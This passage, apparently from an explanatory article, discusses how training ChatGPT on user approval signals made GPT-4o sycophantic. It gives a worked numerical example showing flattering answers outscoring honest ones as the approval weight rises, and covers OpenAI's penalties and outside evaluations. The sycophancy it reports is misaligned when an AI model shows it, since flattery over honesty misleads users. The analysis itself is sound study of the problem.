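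Altman went further in a "code red" memo in December, telling staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Low's repost of the Journal article. He gave topping the LM Arena ranking, where Google's Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI, as an example of success. User signals included the one-click comparisons used in LUPO, the method that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

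OpenAI replied that it had changed its training so that user feedback could not become too powerful. Altman also believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now have the benefits. That is possible, and the earlier made-up example of an honest and a flattering answer shows what it requires. With a weight of 0.4 on user approval, the flattering answer won by 0.72 to 0.68. If OpenAI now subtracted a sycophancy penalty of 0.01 from the honest answer and 0.06 from the flattering one, the honest answer would win by 0.67 to 0.66.

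| Weight on user approval | Honest answer, after penalty | Flattering answer, after penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

With the penalty, the honest answer scores higher at a weight of 0.4, but flattery scores higher again if someone raises the weight to 0.5 and leaves the penalty alone. "Better use" of user signals could mean cleaner data, or ignoring ratings on personal questions, rather than a higher weight. If it does mean a higher weight, OpenAI has to strengthen the penalty too, and it would need to keep measuring sycophancy to know by how much.

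OpenAI also now lets users choose a "friendly" style for ChatGPT or adjust its warmth and enthusiasm, and it took complaints about GPT-5's coldness into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. These changes needn't bring the old problem back, since a friendly tone by itself did not harm people's judgement in Cheng and colleagues' reading experiment. A warm model that still disagrees with people would satisfy both the users who missed GPT-4o and the testers who objected to HH.

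The limited outside evidence suggests the memos haven't undone the gains. Transluce's favourable findings concern GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released more than six months after Altman asked for better use of user signals.
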